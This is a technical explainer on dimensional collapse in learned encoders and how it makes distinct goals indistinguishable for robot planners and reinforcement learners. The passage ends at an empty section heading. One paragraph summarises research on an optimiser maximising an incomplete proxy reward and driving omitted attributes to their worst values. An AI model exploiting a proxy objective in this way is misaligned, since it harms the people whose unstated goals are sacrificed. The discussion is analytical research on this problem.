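# Dimensional collapse in control representations and the goals it makes indistinguishable

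## How an agent is given a goal as a point in a learned space

In representation learning, a neural network learns to summarise images or other inputs as vectors, or lists of numbers. Dimensional collapse is a failure in which these vectors keep their full number of entries but vary in fewer directions than that number allows. This matters in control, where the task is to choose actions for a robot or a simulated agent. Designers often give the agent its goal as one of these vectors and score it by how close it gets to that vector, so two goals that differ only along a lost direction receive the same score.

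Suppose a robot has to push a block across a table to a given position and angle. An engineer could write that goal as three numbers and build sensors to measure them, but every object added to the table adds more numbers. It is much easier to give the robot a photograph of the block in its final place. The robot then has to measure how far its current view is from the photograph. Comparing pixels works badly because, once the block no longer overlaps its place in the photograph, the pixel difference hardly changes with the block's distance. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, rejected pixel distance because similar arrangements of the world can produce very different images.

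Usually, a network called an *encoder*, $e$, turns an observation $o$, here a camera image, into a vector $z = e(o)$, the *embedding*. The same encoder turns a photograph of the finished job, $o_g$, into the *goal embedding* $z_g = e(o_g)$. The *latent distance* is the distance between the two vectors, $\|z - z_g\|$. In the simplest systems this distance is the only feedback, so if turning the block doesn't change the embedding, no amount of practice or search will teach the robot to match the block's angle in the photograph.

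### Distance as a reward

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that picks its actions, so as to collect more of it. The plainest reward for reaching a goal is 1 on arrival and 0 at all other times. As Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain in their survey, such a sparse reward gives the agent nothing to learn from until it first succeeds. A dense reward changes at every step, and the standard way to get one is to reverse the sign of the latent distance:

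$$r = -\|z - z_g\|.$$

Nair and colleagues built their 2018 agent on this formula. Their encoder was half of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and then reconstructs the image from it. They first trained it on images gathered by acting at random. They considered weighting the dimensions of the latent space differently, but Euclidean distance worked better in practice. The policy received only $z$ and $z_g$, not images or true positions, and learned from the distance between them. Since the reward depends only on two vectors, they could also take a stored step of experience, swap in another goal embedding and recompute the reward without moving the robot. Half of these substitute goals were sampled from a distribution fitted to the embeddings rather than encoded from images.

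The formula is still in use. *GoalLadder* (2025) applies it to the highest-rated goal image the system has found so far, and periodically rescores all stored experience as that image changes. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) trains manipulation policies on the negative distance to an average goal embedding, computed from the last frames of several demonstration videos. It adds a bonus near the end of the task because states close to the goal in latent space can still be failures. A small classifier determines when the bonus applies, but its inputs are the same frozen embeddings, so it can only sharpen distinctions that the encoder has kept.

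Latent distance can also determine a sparse reward. In *Wish You Were Here*, Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robot arms on tasks that included plugging an audio jack into a socket. When they relabelled stored experience with new goals, they gave a reward of 1 if the latent distance fell below a threshold $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The reward for the actual task came from the simulator at the end of the episode. The threshold turns the goal from a point into a ball, and every state whose embedding falls inside the ball counts as a full success. An error in the block's angle therefore doesn't reduce the reward if it shifts the embedding by less than $\varepsilon$. Davchev and colleagues addressed a related problem, that an arm within a small distance of the target configuration may still have failed to insert the plug, by drawing the target goals from a growing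 collection of final states that had succeeded.

### Distance as a planning cost

A planner uses the same distance without training a policy. It runs a new search each time it has to choose an action, using a *world model*, which is one or more networks that predict the result of an action. When the world model works on embeddings, the *predictor* is the network that estimates the next embedding from the current one and an action. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the search in full, and *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) follows the same scheme with its own model, LeWM. With LeWM's settings for a block-pushing task, the search runs as follows.

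1. The encoder turns the current image into $\hat z_1$ and the goal image into $z_g$.
2. The planner draws 300 candidate action sequences at random from a Gaussian distribution.
3. The predictor rolls each sequence forward in latent space, $\hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t)$, up to a horizon $H$ of five steps. Each step stands for a block of five actions, so a plan covers 25 steps of the simulator.
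4. Each sequence receives a cost, the squared latent distance between its last predicted embedding and the goal embedding, $\mathcal{C} = \|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$.
5. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, refits the Gaussian to them, and draws again, for up to 30 rounds.
6. The robot executes the plan, the camera takes a new image, and the search starts over.

The sampling scheme in steps 2 to 5 is the cross-entropy method. Maes and colleagues execute all five blocks of a plan before replanning, while Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, execute only the first action. Both use a *terminal* cost, which depends only on where the imagined sequence ends.

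One search with LeWM's settings compares up to 9,000 imagined futures and ranks them only by their latent distance to the goal, so a fault in that distance immediately affects which action the planner chooses. A reinforcement learner uses the same distance during training, where its effects build up in the policy. Planners are convenient for studying such faults because a researcher can change the distance and leave everything else alone.

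Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested a planner in a simulated pair of rooms joined by a doorway. The ordinary latent distance was small when the ball was just across the wall from its goal, and the planner reached the goal in 27 of 50 trials. They then fitted a small network that reshapes the embeddings before the distance is taken, leaving the encoder and the world model frozen, and success rose to 49 of 50. Because the added network used only the frozen embeddings, they must already have contained the information needed to rank the positions better. A latent distance can therefore mislead because it measures the wrong thing, even if the encoder has kept every relevant feature of the scene.

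### How the encoder learns

Few encoders in this line of work learn from labels. In self-supervised learning, an encoder trains on pairs of related observations, such as two distorted copies of one photograph or two views of the table a moment apart, and the loss falls as the embeddings in each pair become more similar. This loss alone doesn't ensure useful embeddings, because an encoder can match every pair perfectly by giving every image the same embedding.

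*RankMe* (Garrido et al., 2023) divides the remedies into two families. A *contrastive* learner pulls related observations together and pushes unrelated ones apart, so a photograph of the block on the left must get a different embedding from a photograph of an empty table. A *non-contrastive* learner does not push individual images apart. Some non-contrastive methods penalize the embeddings of a whole batch, for instance when they bunch up or repeat one another. Others rely on the design of the training, adding a predictor between the two embeddings and a *stop-gradient*, which treats the embedding being predicted as fixed so that training cannot reduce the error by moving it.

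The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, applies the matching idea to prediction. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) describes a JEPA in general terms as predicting the representation of a target from some context. Older models predicted the target's pixels. In a world model, the context is the present image and an action, and the target is the next image. The advantage is that the network does not have to predict details such as the grain of the table top. But the designer does not choose which details the representation leaves out, and a detail that is hard to predict may be one that the goal depends on.

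In DINO-WM, Zhou and colleagues avoid part of the problem by freezing DINOv2, a large image encoder already trained on a general collection of pictures, and training only the predictor. The embedding is a grid of vectors, one for each image patch. LeWM trains its encoder and predictor together, only on recordings of the task, which makes it a cleaner case for studying what information training preserves.

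### LeWM and its test tasks

LeWM's encoder is a small vision transformer with about 5 million parameters. It cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into patches and processes them together with an extra token that summarises the whole image. A small layer then converts the final value of that token into the embedding, a vector of 192 numbers. The colour image contains 150,528 numbers, so the encoder discards most of the image's detail by design.

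The predictor is a larger transformer, with about 10 million parameters. It takes the embeddings of recent frames (three in the block-pushing task) and the actions, and predicts the next embedding. The main term of the training loss is the squared error of that prediction, $\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$. Maes and colleagues use no stop-gradient, so the encoder receives gradients through both the input and target embeddings, and the error can shrink either because the prediction improves or because the target becomes easier to predict. A second term, the Gaussian penalty SIGReg, is meant to keep the embeddings from collapsing. The training data are recorded images and actions, without rewards or task descriptions, so nothing in them directly indicates that a later task will depend on the angle of a block.

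Maes and colleagues test LeWM on four simulated tasks, which recur throughout the literature on latent planning.

- **Push-T** is the running example in two dimensions: an agent pushes a T-shaped block until both block and agent match a target configuration.
- **Two-Room** asks an agent, drawn as a dot, to travel through a door to a target position in the next room.
- **Reacher** has a two-joint arm that must match a whole target pose in the plane, and not merely touch the target with its tip.
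- **OGBench-Cube** is a three-dimensional task in which a robot arm picks up a cube and puts it down at a target location.

Push-T has become the common benchmark, and *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a shared evaluation platform that includes LeWM, uses it as its case study. In LeWM's Push-T trials, the goal is within 25 simulator steps of the start, and the agent may take 50 steps, enough for two full plans.

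A task's success criteria determine which features of a scene are *goal-relevant*, and these criteria differ more between tasks than the similar set-ups suggest. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) gives the usual thresholds. A Push-T trial succeeds if the combined position error of agent and block is under 20 pixels and the block's angle is within about 20 degrees of the target. A Cube trial succeeds if the cube ends up less than 4 centimetres from its target position, whatever the arm's final pose, and even random actions often meet this threshold. An encoder that does not capture rotation would fail many Push-T trials, but this flaw might never affect the success rate on Cube.

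### Covariance, eigenvalues and rank

To find out whether embeddings use the space available to them, one collects many of them, $z_1, \dots, z_N$, with mean $\bar z$, and computes their covariance matrix:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^{\top}.$$

The diagonal of $C$ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how much two coordinates vary together. The variances alone are not enough to detect collapse, because a coordinate can vary without adding new information. For example, an encoder might output the block's horizontal position $x$, its vertical position $y$, and their sum $x+y$. If $x$ and $y$ vary independently with variance 1, the three coordinates have variances 1, 1 and 2. But the first two coordinates determine the third, so the embeddings all lie on a plane in the three-dimensional space.

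Eigenvalues expose this. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the data vary without correlation, and the eigenvalue of each direction is the variance along it. In the example the eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0. The *rank* is the number of eigenvalues above zero, here two. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, diagnose lost directions in this way, from the values of $C$ that drop to zero. (They compute singular values, which for a covariance matrix are the same numbers.)

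Real embeddings seldom give an exact zero. A trace of noise in the third output would lift the rank of the example to three, though nothing of use had changed. Garrido and colleagues therefore use the *effective rank*. They take the singular values of the matrix of embeddings, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues of $C$, scale them so that they sum to one, and compute the exponential of their entropy:

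$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Three equally strong directions give exactly 3. The example gives about 1.9, and a little noise barely moves it.

Neither count measures how many features of the scene the encoder represents. An encoder that represents the block's angle by its sine and cosine uses two directions for one feature, while another might combine several features in a single direction.

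The eigenvalues also determine the average squared latent distance between two embeddings drawn independently from the same collection. Each direction contributes twice its eigenvalue, so the average is twice the sum of the eigenvalues. In the example, the first direction contributes 6 and the second contributes 2, for an average of 8. The third direction contributes nothing to the distance between any pair of images in the collection.

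## Kinds of collapse and what each does to goals

A direction that adds nothing to any latent distance cannot help an agent tell one goal from another. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, treats a goal as an embedding paired with a function that measures progress towards it. When that function is the latent distance, only the embedding changes from one goal to the next. Two goal photographs with the same embedding therefore give the agent the same goal, even if its designer meant them to be different.

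### Complete collapse

Scannell, Kujanpää and colleagues (2024), in *iQRL*, a method for reinforcement learning on learned embeddings, define complete collapse by the condition

$$e(o) = c \quad \text{for every observation } o,$$

where $c$ is a fixed vector. Every goal then has the embedding $c$, and every latent distance is zero. A reinforcement learner whose reward is the negative distance receives 0, the highest reward possible, whatever it does. A threshold reward of 1 arrives before the robot has moved. A planner is no better off if its predictor has also learned to output $c$, because all 300 candidate plans tie at a cost of zero and it has to pick one arbitrarily. The failure is total but easy to notice, since no coordinate of the embedding varies.

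### Dimensional collapse

In dimensional collapse, the embeddings vary but span fewer than the $d$ available dimensions. Hua, Wang and colleagues named this failure in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), after encountering it while fixing complete collapse. When they trained an encoder on small photographs with only a matching loss, all 128 measured coordinates stopped varying. Adding batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each coordinate to unit variance, made every coordinate vary, but the average absolute correlation between pairs was 0.99, so the 128 coordinates carried little more information than one. A layer that also removes correlations reduced this average to 0.00. Linear classifiers trained on the three encoders' representations were right on 35%, 71% and 84% of images, respectively.

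In *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, Li, Efros and Pathak (2022) describe two ways a direction can disappear. A coordinate can become constant, or it can keep varying while the other coordinates determine its value, like the sum $x+y$ in the earlier example. They also found that collapse can be partial. In a small image network with 512 coordinates, roughly 80 directions had almost no variance once the training set was large enough, and a few hundred more had reduced variance.

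So a working definition needs a cut-off. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) counts a direction as collapsed when its eigenvalue is at most some small $\epsilon$. It also compares the rank with both $d$ and the number of samples, because a hundred embeddings cannot span more than a hundred directions, however good the encoder is.

To see what a lost direction does to goals, suppose that the state is a list of $n$ numbers, $x$, and that the encoder is linear, $e(x) = Wx$. Take two states $x$ and $x'$ whose difference lies in a direction that $W$ maps to zero, so $W(x - x') = 0$. Then $Wx = Wx'$, and for every goal state $g$

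$$\|Wx - Wg\| = \|Wx' - Wg\|.$$

If $W(x - x') = 0$, the states $x$ and $x'$ get the same score for every goal. Conversely, if they score the same for every goal, they score the same when the goal is $x$. Since $x$ is then at distance zero from the goal, $x'$ must be too, so $W(x - x') = 0$. The directions that $W$ maps to zero are therefore exactly the ones that no goal can specify. If there is one such direction, the states with a perfect score for a given goal form a line, and the states that score above a reward threshold form a tube around it.

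The number of state directions lost in this way is $n$ minus the rank of $W$. Dimensional collapse instead depends on how the rank compares with $d$, the length of the embedding, which is a design choice unrelated to the task. If three numbers describe the state, a linear encoder with LeWM's 192 outputs must leave at least 189 embedding directions empty, but it can still keep every goal distinguishable.

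### Feature suppression

An encoder suppresses a feature if changing that feature alone never changes the embedding. Goals that differ only in that feature therefore get the same embedding, though the encoder still separates goals that differ in something it records. A covariance matrix of the embeddings is not enough to detect suppression because it doesn't show which features of the scene changed. The test is to change one feature, for example by rotating a block while leaving everything else in place, and compare the embeddings.

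Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) give a statistical version in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* An encoder *suppresses* the block's angle if the embeddings of scenes have the same distribution at every angle, and *distinguishes* it if the embeddings for any two angles never overlap. Many encoders do neither, because the distributions are not all the same but some of them overlap.

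Their definition assumes that features vary independently, which seldom holds in control. An agent has to be next to a block to push it, so even an encoder that records only the agent will produce somewhat different distributions for different block positions. A feature can also be suppressed under the statistical definition but not under the stricter one. Suppose an encoder for a two-joint arm outputs only the sum of the joint angles, as a point on a circle. If both angles are uniform and independent, the embedding has the same distribution whatever the angle of the first joint, so the statistical definition counts that joint as suppressed. Yet moving the joint alone changes the embedding, and the poses the agent cannot tell apart are those with the same sum of angles. The stricter definition is therefore the useful one for questions about goals.

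Sometimes the information is already missing from the encoder's input. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) proves conditions under which a JEPA recovers the true state, and one of them is that no two states produce the same image. A single image of a swinging pendulum breaks this condition because it doesn't show which way the pendulum is moving. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (Hu, 2026) avoids this problem in a pendulum task by including the previous frame in the image.

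### A block at the wrong angle

Let the state be (agent position, block position, block angle), with each feature standardised to variance 1, and treat the angle as an ordinary number that doesn't wrap around. A linear encoder multiplies the three by 1, 1 and $s$. The squared latent distance to the goal is then

$$\mathcal{C} = \Delta_{\text{agent}}^2 + \Delta_{\text{block}}^2 + s^2\,\Delta_{\text{angle}}^2,$$

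where each $\Delta$ is the error in one feature. State A matches the goal except that its angle is off by 2. State B matches it except that its block position is off by 0.1. B is far closer to the goal, as the costs at $s = 1$ confirm. The ranks in the table assume that the features are uncorrelated, and the effective rank follows Garrido and colleagues' formula.

| $s$ | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper state | Rank | Effective rank |
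|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 | B | 3 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | A | 3 | 2.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | A | 2 | 2.00 |

Once $s$ falls below 0.05, a planner would choose A over B. At $s = 0.01$, its objective would be 25 times lower at A. A reinforcement learner rewarded for coming within a latent distance of 0.05 would then get its reward in A, at a distance of 0.02, but not in B, at 0.1. That threshold would tolerate an angle error of up to 5 standard deviations, more than the gap between almost any two angles in the data. With $s = 0$, the objective would be zero at A and would stay zero if A's angle were changed to any other value.

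The last two rows have nearly the same effective rank but need different remedies. At $s = 0.01$, the encoder still distinguishes the angle in Robinson and colleagues' sense, and multiplying the third coordinate by 100 restores the original costs. At $s = 0$, A and the goal have the same embedding, so no function of the embedding can separate them. The designer has to retrain the encoder or get the angle from another source.

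Rescaling also enlarges errors. If the predictor is off by 0.01 in the third coordinate, multiplying by 100 turns this into an error of 1, which is one standard deviation of the angle.

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and Zhong, 2026) describes the small-$s$ case in trained planners, where an object's position and orientation can remain accurately decodable but barely affect the latent distance. In the example with $s = 0.01$, the angle contributes about 0.005% of the average squared distance between two states. *Metric leverage* is a share of this kind.

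### Where rank and lost goals come apart

Low rank can be harmless. In Two-Room, two numbers give the dot's position, so an encoder that used only two directions could still represent every goal. In *Sub-JEPA*, Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2026) loosened LeWM's Gaussian penalty by applying it to low-dimensional projections of the embedding instead of the whole embedding. The effective rank fell and planning success rose. The gains were largest in the two tasks where the rank fell most, Two-Room (from 84% to 95%) and Cube (67% to 76%), and smaller in Push-T (85% to 89%) and Reacher (83% to 84%). Four tasks are too few to show that the lower rank caused the improvement, but they do show that rank can fall without reducing planning success. Scannell and colleagues also doubt that dimensional collapse always harms a reinforcement learner.

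Zhao and colleagues compute effective rank from the eigenvalues, whereas Garrido and colleagues use the eigenvalues' square roots, which gives higher values. The embedding $(x, y, x+y)$ has an effective rank of about 1.75 by the first formula and 1.9 by the second, so effective ranks from different papers are not always comparable.

Rank is considered a better guide to performance in image recognition. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), a practical guide, reports that dimensional collapse is a good proxy for performance on later tasks, and notes that all the measures of collapse it lists are measures of rank. An encoder for general photographs has to serve tasks that depend on many features. Push-T depends on only a few numbers, and an encoder can fill its dimensions with information the task doesn't need.

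For example, an encoder might output the agent's horizontal position, its vertical position and the brightness of the room. If the three vary independently and have equal variance, the covariance matrix has full rank and equal eigenvalues. But the output leaves out the block, so no goal embedding can specify where the block belongs. Robinson and colleagues prove that contrastive training permits an outcome like this. They show that for any chosen feature, one encoder suppresses it, another distinguishes it, and both achieve the lowest possible loss. The proof assumes that features are uniformly distributed on a sphere and takes the limit of infinitely many unrelated images. An encoder can suppress the chosen feature by outputting one of the others, and its embeddings then cover the sphere evenly and have full rank.

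Hu's planning experiments come close to this case. Encoders trained with LeWM's penalty, or with variance and covariance penalties, had effective ranks of 25 to 32 out of 32. Yet when Hu projected their embeddings of a cup onto a plane, tipped cups lay among upright ones. This doesn't prove that the encoders had lost the information about tipping, because a projection can hide differences in other directions. Hu's own method trains the distance between embeddings to reflect how often one state leads to another. It had a lower effective rank, 6 to 18, but planned more reliably towards distant goals.

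A nonlinear encoder can also fold the state space, so that separate states land on the same point. For example, an encoder might output the block's two position coordinates and the cosine of its angle. All three numbers vary and the rank is full, but 40 degrees and −40 degrees have the same cosine. If the goal angle is 40 degrees, a block in the right position at −40 degrees gets a perfect score even though it still needs an 80-degree turn. A probe could recover the size of the angle but not its sign. The covariance matrix cannot reveal the fold because it describes how far the embeddings spread, not which states share a point. The linear argument above doesn't cover this case either, because when a linear encoder merges states, it merges whole lines of them, never isolated pairs.

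Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, give a very small example from reinforcement learning. An agent on a line can step left or right, and its policy receives a code that contains only $|s-g|$, the distance between its position and the goal. A goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right have the same code but need opposite actions. The code is nonetheless perfect for predicting the value of a state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there, because that depends only on the distance. What the policy needs is a code that is *action-sufficient*. If $S$ is the state, $G$ the goal, $Z$ the code and $A$ the best action, the condition is

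$$I(A; G \mid S, Z) = 0.$$

This means that once the policy has the state and the code, knowing the goal would reveal nothing more about which action is best. On a cube task with camera images, Hyeon and colleagues replaced codes trained to predict value with codes trained to predict actions, and success rose from 5% to 53%. The policy took the codes as inputs, but the reward didn't depend on them, so the result suggests that merging goals can harm an agent even when its reward is right.

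Liu and colleagues point out that a JEPA may recover the state only as a mixture of features. For instance, the state may be rotated so that each coordinate combines the block's position with its angle. A rotation makes the coordinates hard to interpret, but unlike collapse, it leaves every distance unchanged, so the scores for every goal stay the same.

### From lost rank to a wrong reward

We need four premises to infer from a collapsed encoder that an agent will pursue the wrong configuration.

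1. The encoder has lost a direction of the state.
2. Success at the task depends on that direction.
3. The optimiser can reach states that the encoder confuses with the goal.
4. Nothing else corrects the score.

If all four hold, the agent can get the best possible score in a wrong configuration. It may still end up in the right one by luck, since both have the same score.

The first premise is that the encoder has lost a direction. Low rank doesn't establish this when the state has few dimensions. A small eigenvalue doesn't either, since the encoder with $s = 0.01$ has lost nothing. Losing a direction can also be harmless. If a robot always holds a cube firmly, the cube's position follows from the gripper's, so an encoder that omits the cube can still separate the goals until the cube slips. A score can be wrong even when no direction is lost. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports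 that in a planner whose embeddings encode position almost perfectly, the latent distance stops separating states more than about 80 units apart and reverses their order beyond 120. The LeWM experiments in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) also show that a state with a smaller latent distance to the goal isn't necessarily closer to it, even on a simple task.

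**A goal that depends on the lost information.** According to *Dual Goal Representations* (2025), an ideal goal representation for reinforcement learning keeps enough information to represent an optimal policy and drops whatever is irrelevant to reaching the goal. A distance that ignored the arm's final pose would still rank outcomes correctly in OGBench-Cube, but not in Reacher. LeWM's encoder is trained without information about the later task, so its designers can't assume that the task won't depend on what the encoder discards.

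**States within reach.** If the block slides in a groove and cannot turn, losing its angle does no harm. If it can turn, the harm depends largely on whether a wrong angle makes the rest of the goal easier to achieve. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a world where sacrificing an omitted part of the goal always helps with the rest. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and a robot maximises a proxy that includes only $J < L$ of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot can always raise the proxy a little by reducing an omitted attribute. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also prove when the damage has no limit. For every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set, and the omitted attributes must be able to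 fall far enough.

Block pushing meets these conditions only in part. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy always rewards more of each attribute it mentions, whereas a latent distance can't be improved past zero. Turning the block the wrong way also doesn't usually free up anything that helps with its position. In that case, an agent whose representation has lost the angle is indifferent to it, and the block ends up at whatever angle the pushing produces. But if the quickest way to the target also spins the block, the optimiser will tend to choose it, because the latent distance doesn't penalise the spin.

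Reinforcement learners often get their reward from somewhere other than the embedding, and that reward may correct for flaws in the embedding. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trained simulated agents on recorded journeys through mazes, with a reward that depended on whether the agent had truly reached the goal. Each goal had a code that listed its distance from a set of landmarks. They added noise until the distances the codes implied for faraway goals correlated negatively with the true ones (−0.41). In a large maze, success fell by 6.4 percentage points with one learning algorithm and 5.1 with another, but neither drop was statistically significant. Codes made of random numbers did as well as exact ones, with 31.9% success against 30.0%.

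But every goal in these experiments still had its own code. With a correct reward, a policy can learn what to do for each code, however arbitrary the codes are. If two maze cells had shared a code, the policy could not have learned to behave differently for each, whatever the reward. A correct reward can therefore make up for bad distances, but not for merged goals when the policy receives the goal only through its code.

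A correction also has to use information that the encoder has not already discarded. The simulator's reward in Davchev and colleagues' experiments does this, but GORDON's classifier does not. LeWM's planner has no second signal.

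## Why contrastive learners lose rank

Contrastive encoders also leave some directions empty, even though pushing unrelated images apart would seem to favor using every available direction. Jing and colleagues identified two ways training can cause this, and both follow from the loss that most contrastive learners share.

### The InfoNCE loss

Take a batch of images. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, and $z_i'$ the embedding of a distorted copy of it, for example a crop with altered colours. Researchers call the distortion an *augmentation*. In Jing and colleagues' version, the InfoNCE loss is

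$$L = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(-\|z_i - z_i'\|^2/2)}{\exp(-\|z_i - z_i'\|^2/2) + \sum_{j \neq i} \exp(-\|z_i - z_j\|^2/2)}.$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the right copy when closer embeddings are more likely to be picked. The loss falls when $z_i'$ moves towards $z_i$ and when the other embeddings move away.

The formula has no term for the number of directions the encoder uses. Suppose the encoder maps every copy to the same point as its original and places the images along a single line, 4 units apart. The two nearest neighbours of an image each add $e^{-8}$, about 0.0003, to the denominator. The loss per image is then below 0.001, although the rank is 1.

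A common variant limits this by rescaling every embedding to unit length and comparing two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, divided by a constant called the temperature. A long line doesn't fit on a sphere of fixed size, so spreading over more directions does lower the loss. Even so, *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (Jeong, Kim and Hero, 2025) reports less dimensional collapse after adding a penalty that pulls the embeddings towards an even spread over the sphere.

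The pushes also cannot restore variation in a direction along which the embeddings no longer vary. Each push acts along the difference between two embeddings, so if all the embeddings lie in a plane, every push does too. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) tracked effective rank during training, averaged over five runs. Contrastive encoders started at a higher rank than encoders trained only to match related images, but their rank did not stabilise without a further penalty.

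### Augmentation that varies more than the data

Jing and colleagues first study a linear encoder, $z = Wx$, trained by gradient descent in very small steps. Its weights change at the rate

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX,$$

$$X = \sum_i \Big[\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}(x_i - x_j)(x_i - x_j)^\top - (1-\alpha_{ii})(x_i' - x_i)(x_i' - x_i)^\top\Big].$$

Here $\alpha_{ii}$ is the probability of the right pick for image $i$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the probability of wrongly picking image $j$. The first term is a weighted covariance of the data, which measures how unrelated images differ. The second is a weighted covariance of the augmentation, which measures how an image differs from its copy. The images that are easiest to confuse get the most weight. For each image, the two terms have the same total weight because the probabilities add up to 1.

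The weights therefore grow along an eigenvector of $X$ if unrelated images differ more in that direction than copies do, and shrink if copies differ more. If $X$ stays fixed, the equation has an exact solution, $W(t) = W(0)\exp(Xt)$. The weights then decay exponentially towards zero along any eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue.

Suppose each scene is described by a block's position and angle, and the weighted data variance is 1 for both features. The augmentation moves the block slightly (variance 0.2) and turns it a lot (variance 1.5). Then $X$ has the entries $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ for position and $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ for angle. If both weights start at 1, the position weight evolves as $e^{0.8t}$ and the angle weight as $e^{-0.5t}$. The last column below assumes that the two features vary equally in the data.

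| $t$ | Weight on position | Weight on angle | Angle's share of the average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.95 | 0.37 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 24.5 | 0.14 | 0.003% |

In the earlier example of the block at the wrong angle, a planner began to prefer the wrong state once the angle's weight fell below 0.05 times the position's. Here the ratio of the two weights falls below 0.05 at about $t = 2.3$. The angle's weight never reaches exactly zero, so rescaling could still recover the angle.

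A feature's share of the distance can shrink even if the augmentation varies no more than the data. If the augmentation's variance in the angle is 0.9 instead of 1.5, both weights grow, but the angle's share still drops to 0.4% by $t = 4$. The weight itself shrinks only if its eigenvalue is negative.

Jing and colleagues checked the prediction in a simulation with a single 16 by 16 weight matrix. The inputs varied equally in all 16 directions, and the augmentation added noise to 8 of them. When they made the noise strong, singular values of the weight matrix vanished.

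Assuming a fixed $X$ is a strong assumption, because $X$ contains the probabilities $\alpha$, which depend on $W$. As the encoder gets better at the guessing game, $\alpha_{ii}$ approaches 1, both terms of $X$ approach zero and the growth stops. The exponential solution is therefore best read as describing early training.

### Small singular values that stay behind

A single linear layer keeps all its directions if every eigenvalue of a fixed $X$ is positive. With two layers, $z = W_2W_1x$, a direction can lag behind the others even when this condition holds.

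The argument follows the singular values of the two matrices, which are the factors by which each matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. Gradient descent leaves the difference $W_1W_1^\top - W_2^\top W_2$ unchanged throughout training. Both matrices keep growing, so this fixed difference becomes negligible beside them. In the limit the layers *align*, meaning that the second layer reads most strongly from the directions to which the first layer writes most strongly. Each singular value $\sigma_1$ of the first layer then has a partner $\sigma_2$ in the second, and they grow together:

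$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = \lambda\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = \lambda\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the strength of $X$ along the input direction that the pair stretches.

Jing and colleagues describe this as growth in proportion to a singular value's own size, but the equations imply that the rate rises faster than that. If the partners are equal, $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2 = \sigma$, the rate is $\lambda\sigma^3$. In a one-layer encoder the rate is $\lambda\sigma$, so the ratio between two singular values with the same $\lambda$ stays constant. With two layers, the ratio of the larger to the smaller grows.

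In the block example, with $\lambda = 1$ for both features, the singular values in each layer start at 0.5 for position and 0.25 for angle. The solution is $\sigma(t) = 1/\sqrt{1/\sigma(0)^2 - 2t}$, and the whole network scales each feature by $\sigma^2$.

| $t$ | Stretch of position | Stretch of angle | Angle's share of the average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 5.9% |
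| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.077 | 0.6% |
| 1.9 | 5.00 | 0.082 | 0.03% |

A one-layer encoder with the same starting stretches would have kept the angle's share at 5.9%. The data and the augmentation treat the two features alike in this example, so the angle's share shrinks only because its weights started smaller, and starting weights are usually random. Its share shrinks even though its stretch grows a little. The effective rank falls towards one, while the rank stays at two.

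At $t = 2$ the formula gives an infinite stretch for position, which is another sign that $X$ cannot stay fixed for long.

In simulations with two 16 by 16 layers, the smallest few singular values of each matrix stayed far below the others, and the covariance of the embeddings had the same gap. Jing and colleagues chose starting weights with distinct singular values, as the proof of alignment requires. With ordinary random weights, they expect only groups of similar singular values to align with each other. Deeper networks lost more directions, and adding a standard nonlinearity between the layers gave a similar result.

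### From linear layers to trained networks

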